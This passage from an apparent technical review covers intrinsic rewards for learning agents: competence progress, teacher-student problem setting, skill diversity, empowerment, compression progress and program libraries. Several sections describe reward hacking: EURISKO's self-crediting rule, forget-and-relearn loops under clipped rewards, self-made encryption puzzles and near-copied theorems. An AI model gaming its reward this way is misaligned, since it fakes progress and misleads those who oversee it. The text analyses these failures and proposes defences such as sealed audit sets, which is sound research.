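If the agent succeeds at growing one plant, the predictor also raises its estimates for goals with similar descriptions. The predictor needs no extra test episodes, whereas testing each of 25,000 goals once would take 25,000 episodes.

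The main experiment used 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes, with eight random seeds. Most of the goals (80%) were impossible, while 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores. Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, with keeping a separate record of successes for every goal, and with keeping one record for each of five expert-defined groups of goals. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a 90% success rate in every category.

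The agent with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, even though the two methods estimated success rates about equally well. Measuring progress helps only once an agent has made some, and the agent with expert groups tried carnivore goals more often through its random picks. MAGELLAN picks at random among all the goals, so it lands on a carnivore goal about once in 1,000 picks. The other agent picks at random among five groups, one of which holds all the impossible goals, so it lands on a carnivore goal once in five picks.

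The predictor also worked on goals held out of training. Its estimates differed from the true success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate records, which give untried goals a success rate of zero. Its average error was highest on carnivores, at 0.30. When the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training, while the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over and did as well as the expert groups.

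Little-Zoo has no chance events, so these results don't show how the method would handle goals that depend on luck. Measuring progress with a predictor that is still learning is also risky. If the predictor first gives an impossible goal a success rate of 0.5 and later corrects it to 0, the system records an absolute progress of 0.5, although the agent's ability has not changed.

### Teachers paid for a student's improvement

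Choosing goals by progress fails when the agent never succeeds at any goal that matters, because it then makes no progress on any of them. Reinforcement learning fails too, since there is no success to reinforce. Somebody has to give the agent easier goals that lead towards the hard ones.

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, train a language model to write such goals. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student, and a collection of mathematics problems that the model failed to solve in 128 attempts each. It then repeats five steps:

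1. The teacher writes new problems with answers, and the system divides them into sets of 64.
2. For each set, the student trains briefly on the problems, in 10 steps of 8 problems each.
3. The trained student attempts 64 of the hard problems.
4. The teacher's reward for the set is the student's accuracy after this training minus its accuracy before, averaged over several repetitions of the training.
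5. The student goes back to its earlier state, unless the teacher's average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01. In that case the student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point.

The teacher never sees the hard problems. The hope is that a model can write easy exercises on the calculus rules needed for a difficult question, even if it can't solve the question itself.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the teacher's problems raised the student's success rate on hard problems from MATH, a standard collection, fourfold when it had one attempt and twofold when it had 32. On a second collection, HARP, the gains were twofold and 1.5-fold, respectively. The starting rates were very low because the researchers had selected problems on which the model always failed. Still, training directly on the hard problems barely helped, and the teacher's problems also helped on a third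 collection that the researchers had not used to reward the teacher.

Sundaram and colleagues also compared SOAR with teachers that received rewards common in self-play, such as a reward for problems of suitable difficulty. The measured-improvement reward led to better students. The other rewards tended to make training unstable or to leave the teacher writing the same few kinds of question. Well-posed problems helped the student even when most of the teacher's answers were wrong. Wrong answers are probably less dangerous here than in R-Zero because the teacher's reward depends on real problems with known answers, so the teacher loses its reward if its problems mislead the student.

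However, the reward is coarse. One more correct answer among 64 raises accuracy by 0.016, which exceeds the threshold for keeping a trained student. *GASP* (2026) points out that the reward can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard, and that computing each reward requires repeatedly training and testing the student.

*CompassPlay* put figures on this expense by rebuilding SOAR and comparing it with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward and its own estimate of progress, neither of which requires training a copy of the student. The estimate has the form

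**reward = cosine of the angle between two gradients**

A gradient here is the direction in which training on a problem would push the model's parameters. One gradient comes from the new problem and the other from a set of reference problems. The reward is 1 if training on both would push the model in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The results at the end of training were:

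| Reward for the problem-setter | GPU-hours | Coding average (%) | Mathematics average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 0 | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Difficulty | 71 | 57.6 | 47.9 |
| Estimated progress | 95 | 59.2 | 50.6 |
| Measured progress (SOAR, rebuilt) | 109 | 42.2 | 33.2 |

The rebuilt SOAR left the model worse than it started. This is weak evidence against the original, because the researchers ran their version only once, had to change the method in five ways and tested general ability, whereas SOAR is designed for problems the model can't solve. But the comparison does show how little information the method produces for the computation it uses. Each round required 16 training runs and produced between two and four different reward values for 256 problems. The estimated reward's advantage over the difficulty reward also shrinks when both use the same computing time.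 At 69 GPU-hours, it was about one percentage point in coding and less in mathematics.

An estimate of progress is also easier to exploit than a measurement. In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the problem-setter was shown a theorem that the solver had already proved and asked to write a related one. The proof of the original theorem supplied the reference gradient, so the problem-setter could match it most reliably by copying the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept the share below 0.5% from the 60th round onwards.

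### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Some rewards for skill don't measure progress at all. The best known comes from a method called Diversity Is All You Need, or DIAYN. Before each episode, the system draws a skill number at random and gives it to the policy as an input. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses the number. The reward is

**intrinsic reward = log₂ q − log₂ p**

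where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number and p is the probability of drawing that number. With four skills, p is 1/4. The agent earns 0 bits if the discriminator can only guess and 2 bits if it is certain. A separate term encourages the policy to vary its actions within each skill. The agent therefore learns to behave in a visibly different way for each number, without anyone specifying a goal.

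In the corridor with four doors, the agent can assign one door to each number. The discriminator then identifies the skill from the room, and the agent earns 2 bits at every step from then on. The agent has no reason to learn the rule, and the reward never fades, because it measures how different the skills are, not whether they are improving.

Belikov describes similar solutions in other settings. An agent that starts at the centre of a circle can divide the circle into slices and step a short way into a different one for each skill, without exploring the rest. Adding more skills may only make the slices thinner. A robot can wave its arms in a different pattern for each skill. The reward also discourages two skills from ending in the same state. If a robot has learned to put a spoon in a mug by picking up the spoon, it has a reason not to learn to do it by scooping up the spoon with the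 mug.

Diversity Progress brings in a measure of improvement. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, start from a practical problem with choosing which skill to practise. An earlier method practised the skills that already earned the most, and its practice shrank to a handful of skills. DIAYN avoids this by choosing uniformly at random, but it then spends as much time on skills that have stopped improving as on those that are improving fastest. Diversity Progress scores each choice by how much the discriminator improves:

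**diversity progress = average, over all skills, of (earlier discriminator error − recent discriminator error)**

The error for the skill in use is 1 minus the probability that the discriminator assigns to it. The error for any other skill is the probability that the discriminator wrongly assigns to that skill. The average covers all skills because practising one can make others easier to identify. If there are five skills, and practising skill A lowers the error by 0.2 for A, by 0.1 for B and not at all for the rest, A scores (0.2 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.06.

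In tests with 20 skills, the choice of skills didn't collapse as it had in the earlier method. In a simulated running robot, the skills became distinguishable earlier than with DIAYN, although DIAYN eventually caught up. The evidence for the speed-up is a plot in which the skills form clearer clusters after 100 rounds of training, which gives little indication of whether the skills are useful. Diversity Progress changes only which skill the agent practises. The reward for performing a skill still depends on how easy the skill is to identify, so the agent can slice up the circle near its centre as before, but sooner.

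Such skills may also prepare an agent poorly for later tasks. In Pappalardo's grid worlds, agents pre-trained with DIAYN did worse on new tasks than those trained with ULEE.

### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards an agent for being in a position to affect what happens next. Its definition is

**empowerment = entropy of the next state − average entropy of the next state once the action is known**

calculated for whichever mix of actions makes the difference largest. In the middle of an empty grid, an agent that can move in four directions can produce four different next states, which is 2 bits of entropy. Once the action is known, the next state is certain, so the empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. In front of a television that shows one of eight patterns at random, whatever the agent does, the empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0. An empowerment reward therefore doesn't hold the agent in front of noise it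 can't influence.

In practice, Belikov explains, an agent can estimate the reward by training a network to guess the action from the states before and after it:

**intrinsic reward = log₂ (probability given to the true action by the network) − log₂ (probability of the action under the policy)**

Suppose the agent now faces a switch with 64 settings and can select any of them in one action. If it chooses at random, each action has a probability of 1/64, and the resulting setting shows exactly which action it took. Each action therefore earns 0 − (−6) = 6 bits, three times as much as a move in the middle of the grid. The agent has no reason to leave, although it learns nothing more once it can work the switch. An agent with a notebook could earn a similar reward by writing random symbols in it.

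Measuring empowerment only one step ahead can also miss useful abilities. Suppose a lamp lights up after two button presses if the two buttons differ. The first press changes nothing visible, and an agent that doesn't remember it can't predict what the second will do, so empowerment is zero at each press. Empowerment over both presses together is 1 bit. But longer horizons make empowerment harder to calculate, and the agent is still drawn to the switch with many settings.

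Belikov thinks all information-based rewards are prone to traps of this kind and doubts that changing the agent alone can remove them. In his proposed experiment with limited resources, each action uses energy, and low energy makes the agent's movements unreliable. Its empowerment therefore falls if it stays at the switch too long, and it has to leave to find food, but nothing in the reward stops it from returning afterwards.

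### Where the goals come from

Rewarding competence progress would eventually let the agent leave the switch, because its success rate on each setting stops rising once it reaches 1. How long the agent stays depends on how the designer wrote the list of goals. If each of the 64 settings is a separate goal and opening a door is one more, progress on the switch can add up to 64 and progress on the door to only 1, even if the designer intended no preference between them.

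Unnecessary goals do less harm when the agent can't reach them. The Minecraft list turned out to contain six items, besides the 107, that the agent could not obtain. The agent made no progress on them, so the system had little reason to spend practice on them.

A missing goal is more serious. Suppose the corridor agent's goal in each room is to name the next pattern before the screen lights up, but the designer leaves out the goal for the rule room. The agent always succeeds in the blank room, succeeds one time in eight in the noise room, and does no better than guessing in the locked room. Its progress is zero on every goal, just as it would be if it had learned everything it could. The one skill that would make further progress possible has no goal, so the agent could learn it only by accident.

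Even when an agent finds its own goals, the designer limits what those goals can be. Pappalardo's agents take their goals from states they have visited, but the designer decides which features of a state count. In one version, a goal is the number of objects of each kind in the grid. Pushing a box against a door doesn't change any of these numbers, so the system can't set it as a goal. In another version, a goal is the agent's position and the exact layout of the grid. This version can include the box against the door, but it also treats every trivial rearrangement as a separate goal. Language covers far more goals. Little-Zoo's instructions and scenes combine into about 20 million, but the designers wrote every instruction.

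SOAR restricts goals the least, since its teacher can write any problem, including kinds that nobody thought to list. But the teacher gets a reward only if an exercise improves the student's score on the hard problems that the researchers supplied. It therefore gets no reward for teaching a skill that none of those problems requires, even if the skill might be useful elsewhere.

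## Rewarding the formation of concepts

An agent can improve its predictions, or its success at a list of goals, by learning each case separately. But it then has no concepts, because a concept has to shorten descriptions or solutions in cases beyond the one it came from. A designer can apply this definition by having the agent measure the length of its descriptions in bits and rewarding it for shortening them.

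### Paying for the bits saved

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a reward for forming concepts. The reward requires a compressor, a program that shortens data in such a way that the original can still be recovered exactly.

1. The agent stores everything it observes and does.
2. It counts the bits that its present compressor needs for this history.
3. It spends some computing time improving the compressor.
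4. It counts the bits that the improved compressor needs for the same history.
5. It receives the difference as its reward:

**intrinsic reward = bits needed by the old compressor − bits needed by the new compressor**

A world model can serve as a compressor, because an agent that predicts well needs to record only where its predictions went wrong.

Suppose a screen has shown 1,000 symbols drawn from a set of four. Each symbol takes 2 bits to store, so the whole log takes 2,000 bits. The compressor then finds that the log is the same sequence of 20 symbols repeated. Storing the sequence takes 40 bits and the instruction to repeat it takes, say, another 30, so the new description is 70 bits long. The agent's reward is 1,930, the number of bits saved. If the compressor finds nothing more on its next attempt, the reward is zero.

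A few irregularities reduce the reward but don't eliminate it. If the screen broke the pattern 50 times, the description would have to list the exceptions. Each would take about 10 bits for its position among the 1,000 symbols and 2 bits for the symbol itself, which adds 600 bits and leaves a reward of 1,330. A screen that showed random symbols would produce no reward, because its log has no shorter description.

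The count must include the length of the compressor itself. Schmidhuber warns that a compressor could otherwise store the entire history and reproduce it perfectly without finding any regularity. In the example, such a compressor would take up 2,000 bits and save none. He also suggests a version that counts computing time, in which doubling the running time adds as much to the count as one extra bit.

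No program can find the shortest description of every set of data, so the reward depends on which regularities the agent's compressor can find. For example, a very short program generates all the digits of π, but an agent that predicts each digit statistically from the few before it does no better than guessing. That agent would treat the digits as noise and stop studying them. The reward may also arrive long after the actions that made it possible, since the compressor runs on its own schedule, so the agent has trouble working out which actions to repeat.

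### Savings that carry over to nothing else

Schmidhuber expects concepts to appear as a by-product of compression. A compressor that has stored many faces can save space by keeping one prototype face and recording each new face as deviations from it. The law of gravity similarly shortens the records of every falling apple. Both are concepts in the sense used here, but a regularity that saved as many bits and never came up again would have earned the same reward. For example, the pattern of 20 symbols earned 1,930 bits and may be of no use on any other screen.

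Most of the bits in an image are in the fine detail. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) shows a drawing of a face whose features follow a simple geometric scheme, but whose texture has no obvious short description. A compressible texture is a bigger problem for the designer. Suppose a robot's camera records 10,000 pixels per image. A slightly better model of a carpet's weave might save 0.1 bits per pixel, or 1,000 bits per image. Learning that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa might save only 20 bits per image, because it only helps predict where the ball will come out. The robot would therefore get 50 times as much reward for learning about the carpet as for learning about the ball, although knowing about hidden objects would help it with far more tasks.

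Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, separate three things that can happen when a new observation joins the agent's compressed history. The observation may be random relative to what the agent knows. It may contain a regularity of its own. Or it and the history may each make the other shorter to describe, which is the case they consider most interesting. A designer could measure this third case directly:

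**shared saving = bits for A alone + bits for B alone − bits for A and B together**

In the corridor with four doors, let A be the log from the rule room and B the log from the locked room after it has opened. Each log compresses to 100 bits alone, including 60 bits for the rule. Together they compress to 140 bits because the compressor encodes the rule only once, so the shared saving is 60 bits. A pattern that occurs in only one room has a shared saving of 0, however many bits it saves there.

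This measure still has two weaknesses. The designer has to decide what counts as a separate case, and if both rooms have the same carpet, its weave will also produce a shared saving.

### Why a new concept looks like a loss

A concept takes up space before it saves any. Suppose one costs 300 bits to write down and saves 4 bits each time the agent uses it. Its net value is then

**net saving = 4 × number of uses − 300**

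which is −220 after 20 uses, 0 after 75 and +500 after 200. A reward paid at once counts only the uses that are already in the stored history. If there have been 20, the concept makes the total description 220 bits longer, and a compressor that accepts only improvements will reject it. The agent then has no reason to look for the next 55 uses, and it can't form any further concepts that build on this one.

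This can happen early in the rule room. Suppose its rule takes 60 bits to state. Fourteen visits produce a log of only 28 bits, so storing the log takes fewer bits than storing the rule. The locked room would then stay shut, even though the same rule would save more bits there.

An agent that learns quickly also earns less reward. The agent earns 1,930 for finding the 20-symbol pattern after all 1,000 symbols. If the compressor had found it after 40 symbols, the log would have been 80 bits long and the agent would have earned 10. The remaining 960 symbols would have earned nothing, since both the old and new compressors would have predicted them.

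The obvious remedy is to also count expected future uses. With 20 uses so far and 100 more expected, the concept above is worth 4 × 120 − 300 = 180 bits, and the agent keeps it. But this requires a forecast. Herrmann and Schmidhuber agree that an open-ended learner needs one, since it has to decide where to direct its effort before it knows the result. They see three difficulties in learning to make such forecasts. What the agent finds interesting changes as it learns, measuring how much progress something brings can take a full training run, and it is hard to tell which of many training examples produced the progress.

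Their own forecast uses past progress. They prove, for an idealised computer, that the chance of another drop in description length shrinks exponentially with the computing effort since the last drop, and they report that tests on three simple computing systems confirm the theory. An agent therefore has a reason to stop working on data that has yielded nothing for a long time. However, the result concerns further computation on the same data, so an agent can't use it to predict how often a concept will be useful in tasks it hasn't met yet.

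### Libraries of program parts

The best-developed method for rewarding concepts directly avoids images and works with short programs. DreamCoder, which several later systems build on, alternates between solving problems and tidying up its solutions. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using a library of parts and a neural network that suggests which parts to try. While "asleep", it looks for pieces that its solutions have in common and considers adding them to the library. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the quantity that it tries to reduce:

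**total length = length of the library + length of all the solutions written with that library**

The system adds a new part to the library only if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Suppose a routine takes 12 symbols to write out and 1 symbol to call. If two solutions contain it, writing it out twice takes 24 symbols, while storing it once and calling it twice takes 14, so the system keeps it. The routine makes up for its own length by the second use because each call replaces an exact copy of it. A concept that only makes predictions slightly better, like the one that saves 4 bits at a time, needs many more uses.

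DreamCoder learned parts for editing text, processing lists and drawing graphics. Its successors mostly improve the search for shared parts or apply the idea elsewhere. According to *VeriBase* (2026), Stitch finds shared parts more efficiently, LILO uses a language model to help write the programs and also documents the parts it finds, and DreamProver builds a library of lemmas that it can use to prove new theorems. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding the single most useful part belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method, even when the programs are just lists of symbols.

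These systems have done well on fixed sets of tasks, but like the reward for bits saved, they judge a concept only by how much it would have helped in the past. *Peano* (2022), which describes a system that learns reusable steps for mathematical proofs, points out that its method counts a step as useful only if it would have helped with many past problems. Mathematicians can often see the promise of a step after one example. Paul Erdős once used probability to prove a result that involved no randomness, and others turned that one argument into a method now common throughout combinatorics. DreamCoder's rule, by contrast, would reject the 12-symbol routine if it had been used only once, because storing it would take 13 symbols instead of 12.

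Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested whether people look further ahead, using the task in which participants build patterns on a grid and save helpers for later. In one experiment, 30 people built 14 patterns, each of which extended an earlier one. A program that chose helpers by how much they shortened past solutions did almost as well as one that knew all the tasks in advance. In the other experiment, another 30 people built 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group shared a hidden shape, but copying an earlier pattern was never the shortest way to build the next. The helpers that people saved most frequently shortened the full set of solutions more than the program's did, and came close to the best possible choice. In both experiments, people's helpers also shortened the solutions more than those chosen by a language model, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting.

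So people can choose concepts that will be useful later, at least when the tasks follow a pattern. But the comparison used the helpers most popular across the whole group, and an individual's library may well be worse. The study also didn't build a program that forecasts future tasks, so it shows that forecasting them is possible but not how to do it.

### AM and EURISKO

If a count of past uses undervalues new concepts, the designer can instead try to judge a concept by its own properties. Douglas Lenat's program AM did this in the 1970s. It began with elementary ideas about sets and used 243 hand-written rules, by the count in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025). Some rules proposed new concepts and others scored how interesting they were, and AM worked on whatever had the highest score. For example, AM applied a rule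 for examining extreme cases to the number of divisors a number has, which led it to the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

AM started with sets and reached counting, arithmetic, primes and some well-known conjectures about them, but then it produced less and less of interest. Lenat attributed this to his rules, which he had written with sets and simple arithmetic in mind and which gave poor guidance about the concepts AM had since invented. In a later paper with John Seely Brown, he also credited much of the early success to the programming language, Lisp, in which small changes to a short mathematical definition often produce another meaningful one. Neither explanation is a good reason to write a longer list of rules.

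Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could change its rules as well as its concepts. Each rule had a score that went up when the rule helped to make a valuable discovery. One rule it produced looked for concepts that already had high scores and added its own name to the list of their discoverers. Its score rose quickly although it had discovered nothing. An agent could exploit a reward for useful concepts in the same way if it could edit the record of which concepts helped.

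### Conjectures that an agent sets itself

Mathematics is still the most popular testing ground, because a computer can check proofs and there are endless new statements to prove. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) observes that a novelty bonus, which rewards every new state, works well in a maze but not in mathematics, where only some new states are interesting. An agent could earn the bonus forever by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on.

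Several recent systems therefore pose their own conjectures and look for ones that they can only just prove. Minimo (2024) trains one model to propose statements and prove them, and STP (2025) uses the same criterion with a language model. This approach applies a difficulty band to theorems and has the same weakness as other difficulty bands. A prover could work through sums with longer and longer numbers, each slightly harder than the last, without learning an idea. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that Minimo also can't introduce its own definitions. It could in principle prove things about primes, but it would have to spell out "a number with exactly two divisors" each time, so it can't form the most useful kind of concept.

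Another criterion divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, so a 10-symbol statement with a 500-symbol proof scores 50. This is a form of compression, since a later proof can cite the statement instead of repeating its proof. But the ratio doesn't account for how many later proofs will cite it. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) gives counterexamples in both directions. A short statement scores high if checking it takes pages of routine calculation, whereas Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes scores low because its proof is short.

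Gangloff also tested such criteria against mathematicians' choices. The test used Mathlib, a large shared library of machine-checked mathematics, and three records of which theorems people consider important: those contributors mark as main results, those on curated lists, and those with names. A criterion's score is how often it ranks an important theorem above an ordinary one from the same field, so guessing scores 50%. The proof-to-statement ratio scored 67% to 69%, the number of layers of earlier results beneath a theorem scored 71% to 73%, and a weighted mix of features available as soon as a theorem is proved scored 78% to 83%.

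### Learning a measure of interest

The weights in that mix came from people's choices, and the three groups shared most of their preferences. A single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of separate sets. The shared weights favour a proof that is long relative to its statement and rests on a deep chain of results from several fields. In Metamath, a library built by a different community, they predicted a list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to that library. Hand-written rules like Lenat's may therefore have failed partly because somebody had to guess how much each consideration matters.

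Tsoukalas and colleagues learned a measure in another way, by seeing which one leads an agent to good mathematics. Their agent starts with a few definitions and builds new ones by fixed operations, such as combining two definitions or negating one. A short program scores each new concept, and the agent develops the ones with high scores. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes variations on the most successful scoring programs over 64 rounds. A scoring program succeeds if its agent rediscovers many items on a list that the researchers took from a textbook, with 180 items for number theory and 67 for a number system with only 27 elements. The average number of items found in a 60-second run, with standard deviations, was:

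| How the agent scored concepts | Starting from zero and "add one" | Starting from basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 ± 2.3 | 4.4 ± 2.2 | 2.3 ± 1.2 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.2 ± 2.8 | 8.6 ± 3.2 | 5.4 ± 1.9 |
| Programs that GPT-4o wrote without feedback | 5.3 ± 1.1 | 6.5 ± 2.0 | 2.4 ± 0.4 |
| Evolved programs | 10.2 ± 1.7 | 22.4 ± 2.7 | 11.3 ± 4.1 |
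| Evolved programs with a shared library | 9.6 ± 3.0 | 24.0 ± 10.5 | 9.8 ± 4.8 |

Feedback mattered more than the language model's first ideas, which performed worse than a preference for short constructions. The last row shows a version that saved useful subroutines and offered them to the language model in later rounds. It improved faster at first in two of the three settings, then fell behind because the model kept reusing the saved subroutines and tried fewer new ideas. A library of once-useful concepts can therefore slow an agent down.

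The search and the final test used the same textbook list, so the table doesn't show that an evolved measure would find anything outside that list. The best average is only 13% of the number-theory list. The evolved measures also scored equality far too highly, which filled the agent's theory with redundant statements. When an agent discovered primes, it usually had so many other concepts that it seldom tried the actions that would have developed the concept of primes. AM had a similar problem when its rules no longer suited the concepts it had invented.

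### Language models as judges

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find worth knowing, so a designer can use one to choose which problems an agent should learn to solve next. OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness") does this, as does its successor OMNI-EPIC, in which the agent's tasks are computer programs. Using a language model can filter out trivial variations that a progress reward would accept. For example, a robot that has learned to stack three blocks may still make some progress by learning to stack three red ones.

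Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked in practice but doubt that it generalises. The judge effectively predicts what a human would want to learn next, and an artificial agent with different knowledge and a different way of learning may gain most from something else. They add that a language model has no special insight into what it is about to understand. In fields that people haven't explored, its judgements about which directions are promising may be worthless.

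Gangloff's test gives some idea of how good the human part of the judgment is. An open language model with 32 billion parameters rated how significant mathematicians would find each theorem, and the score was again the percentage of correctly ranked pairs:

| Basis for the ranking | Marked as main results | On curated lists | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, shown the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
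| Features of the theorem and its proof | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Judge and features together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

When the judge was also given the proof, it matched the features on two of the records and beat them on the curated lists, apparently by using information about which results people teach and survey. Memory of particular papers doesn't explain its success, because on 1,418 research papers that appeared after the model's release, it identified the results that authors stated in their introductions at least as well as on older papers.

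The results were very different for definitions, which are much closer than theorems to what this reference calls concepts. Contributors to Mathlib have marked 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as important. The judge ranked 55% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. Ranking by the features available when the definition was written got 61% right, and ranking by how much later work used the definition did best, at 68%. For theorems, adding later use to the features did not improve the predictions. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible.

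The test used language models from 2024 as judges, and current models may do better. It also measures agreement with mathematicians, so it can't show whether an agent would learn more by following the models' judgments. But a designer who plans to use a language model to decide which new concepts to reward should first check that its judgments are better than chance.

### Whether compression is enough

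There is a respectable argument that compression is enough in principle. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) cites early results in learning theory proving that a learner that explains its data in fewer bits will do better on new data. *Compression is all you need* (2026) extends the argument to mathematics and proposes that an AI agent should stay where compression is possible. It finds that statements in Mathlib stay about the same length however many layers of definitions lie beneath them, but grow exponentially with the number of layers when written out in basic symbols. Almost any layered set of definitions would show this pattern, because each layer that uses the one below twice doubles the written-out length. The finding therefore shows that mathematicians build definitions in layers, but not how they choose which ones to build.

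The learning-theory argument also assumes that new data resemble the old. If they do, concepts that shortened the description of past data will keep doing so for future data, and counting bits is enough. The second pattern-building experiment deliberately broke this assumption, and the method that considered only past tasks did worse than people. This result is still consistent with compression as a goal, because the best helpers were the ones that saved the most over all the tasks, but it shows that an agent needs some way to guess what the remaining tasks will be.

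Human judgment is one source of such guesses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* suggests limiting people's role to choosing a simple, natural class of problems, such as solving equations, and rewarding the agent for how many it can solve. The agent would then be free to form whatever concepts help. Nobody would have to judge the concepts, but the agent would get no reward for a concept that helps with none of the chosen problems.

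For now, the evidence favours using human judgment to choose which concepts to try, then keeping or dropping them based on measured savings. Gangloff proposes that an exploring agent keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. Under this proposal, the 300-bit concept would go into the library on trial, and the agent would receive a reward once the concept had saved more bits than its definition takes up.

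Keeping concepts on trial has drawbacks. Adding 100 trial concepts to a library of 100 raises the information needed to pick each part of a solution from about 6.6 bits to 7.6, and it gives the agent more combinations to search. The reward for the 300-bit concept also comes only after its 75th use, so an agent that gives little weight to distant rewards will have hardly any reason to form it.

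## Keeping the agent from faking progress

A progress reward compares two measurements of the agent's error, and the agent can influence both because it trains the model being scored and usually chooses the test data. So an agent can collect the reward without learning anything useful, much as one of EURISKO's rules raised its own score by claiming part of the credit for other discoveries. This cheating can emerge without anyone programming it, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that brings in reward, including exploiting flaws in the scoring.

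Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, work out when a progress reward is safe from faked progress. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. The paper is a June 2026 preprint, and its experiments use only synthetic data, but its main proofs are a few lines long, and Mittal and Gupta also checked them in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs.

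### First loss minus last loss

The proposal depends on an audit set, a fixed body of test data that the agent neither selects nor trains on. After each training step, a program outside the agent's control measures the model's average loss on this set, which is the same kind of logarithmic error as in the corridor with four doors. The reward is

**intrinsic reward = audit loss before the step − audit loss after the step**

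Progress counted in this way is signed, which means that the agent pays for any step that makes the model worse. Call the loss at the start L₀, the loss after the first step L₁, and so on. Over three steps the agent collects

**(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃) = L₀ − L₃**

because the losses in the middle cancel, as in the telescoping sum behind Curiosity-Critic. If the loss goes from 2 bits to 1.5, back up to 1.8 and down to 1.2, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8, or 2 − 1.2. The same holds for any number of steps, so the total is always the first loss minus the last. Since this kind of loss can't fall below zero, the agent can never collect more than the loss it started with.

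Noise raises the lowest loss a model can reach. Suppose the audit set consists of patterns from the noise room, where even the best possible model has a loss of 3 bits, and the untrained model is so overconfident that its loss is 4 bits. The agent can then earn only 1 bit in total, however long it watches.

The guarantee covers only the loss. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time but is always 99% confident. Its loss is about 2.67 bits. If it lowers its confidence to 60%, the loss falls to 0.97 bits, and the agent earns 1.7 bits of reward without changing a single answer. The predictions have really improved, and the agent can earn this reward only once, but it hasn't learned a new concept or skill.

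The rewards cancel only if the test stays the same, negative rewards stay negative, and the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones.

### Forgetting and relearning

Designers often replace negative rewards with zero, as Bhaskara and Wang did in the grid-world test of Curiosity-Critic. This clipping lets the agent earn rewards repeatedly for learning the same thing.

Suppose the agent in the corridor with four doors visits the rule room once, which lowers its error there from 2 bits to 1.8. It then trains on something else until it has forgotten what it learned, and the error returns to 2. The payments depend on how the designer counts:

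| What counts | Learning | Forgetting | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses (signed) | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Gains only (clipped) | +0.2 | 0 | 20 bits |
| Size of any change (absolute) | +0.2 | +0.2 | 40 bits |

The rule room and the locked room together contain only 4 bits of learnable error, so with clipping the loop earns five times as much as learning everything in the corridor. The loop also becomes more rewarding than real learning quite early. If forgetting takes one step, the loop earns an average of 0.1 bits per step, which is more than the eighth visit to the rule room earns. The last row shows why absolute progress is a bad reward for the policy, although it is useful for choosing goals to practise.

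Training a neural network on one thing often overwrites something else it has learned, so an agent needs no special ability to forget. This happened to the Minecraft agent that practised goals only when its success on them was rising.

Mittal and Gupta tested the loop by moving a model back and forth between better and worse states. The clipped rewards added up to 1.417 on average, although the model ended with an audit loss 0.072 higher than at the start. Clipping overstated the progress in all 20 runs. The signed rewards added up to −0.072, because their sum always equals the net decrease in audit loss.

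### Progress on data that the agent chose

Most progress rewards in use test the model on the agent's own experience. The test then changes each time, so the losses don't cancel, and the agent can collect unlimited reward.

Signed counting doesn't stop an agent from creating puzzles just to solve them. In a well-known objection to compression rewards, an agent builds a device that scrambles a million zeros with a secret 128-bit key. The output looks random, and no practical compressor can shorten it. The device then reveals the key, and the description of the output shrinks to little more than the key and the instructions for unscrambling. The agent earns nearly a million bits of reward, has the device pick a new key and starts again. It really has compressed its history each time, but only by solving a puzzle it set up for that purpose. With an audit set, it would earn nothing, because the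 keys don't help predict anything in the set.

Mittal and Gupta measured how much the two ways of scoring can differ. Total progress was between 29.0 and 30.0 when scored on the model's own training stream and between 0.72 and 0.74 when scored on the audit set, so the stream overstated progress by a factor of about 40. An improvement of 29 is impossible on any fixed set in these experiments, because the researchers capped the loss on each answer at about 4.6.

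Choosing the data cleverly doesn't seem to account for most of the overstatement, which was about the same at the lowest and middle settings of bias in the stream. At the highest setting, the audit loss got slightly worse. Some of the overstatement may come from testing the model on the examples it has just trained on, which was also the flaw in the simplified version of Schmidhuber's 1991 reward.

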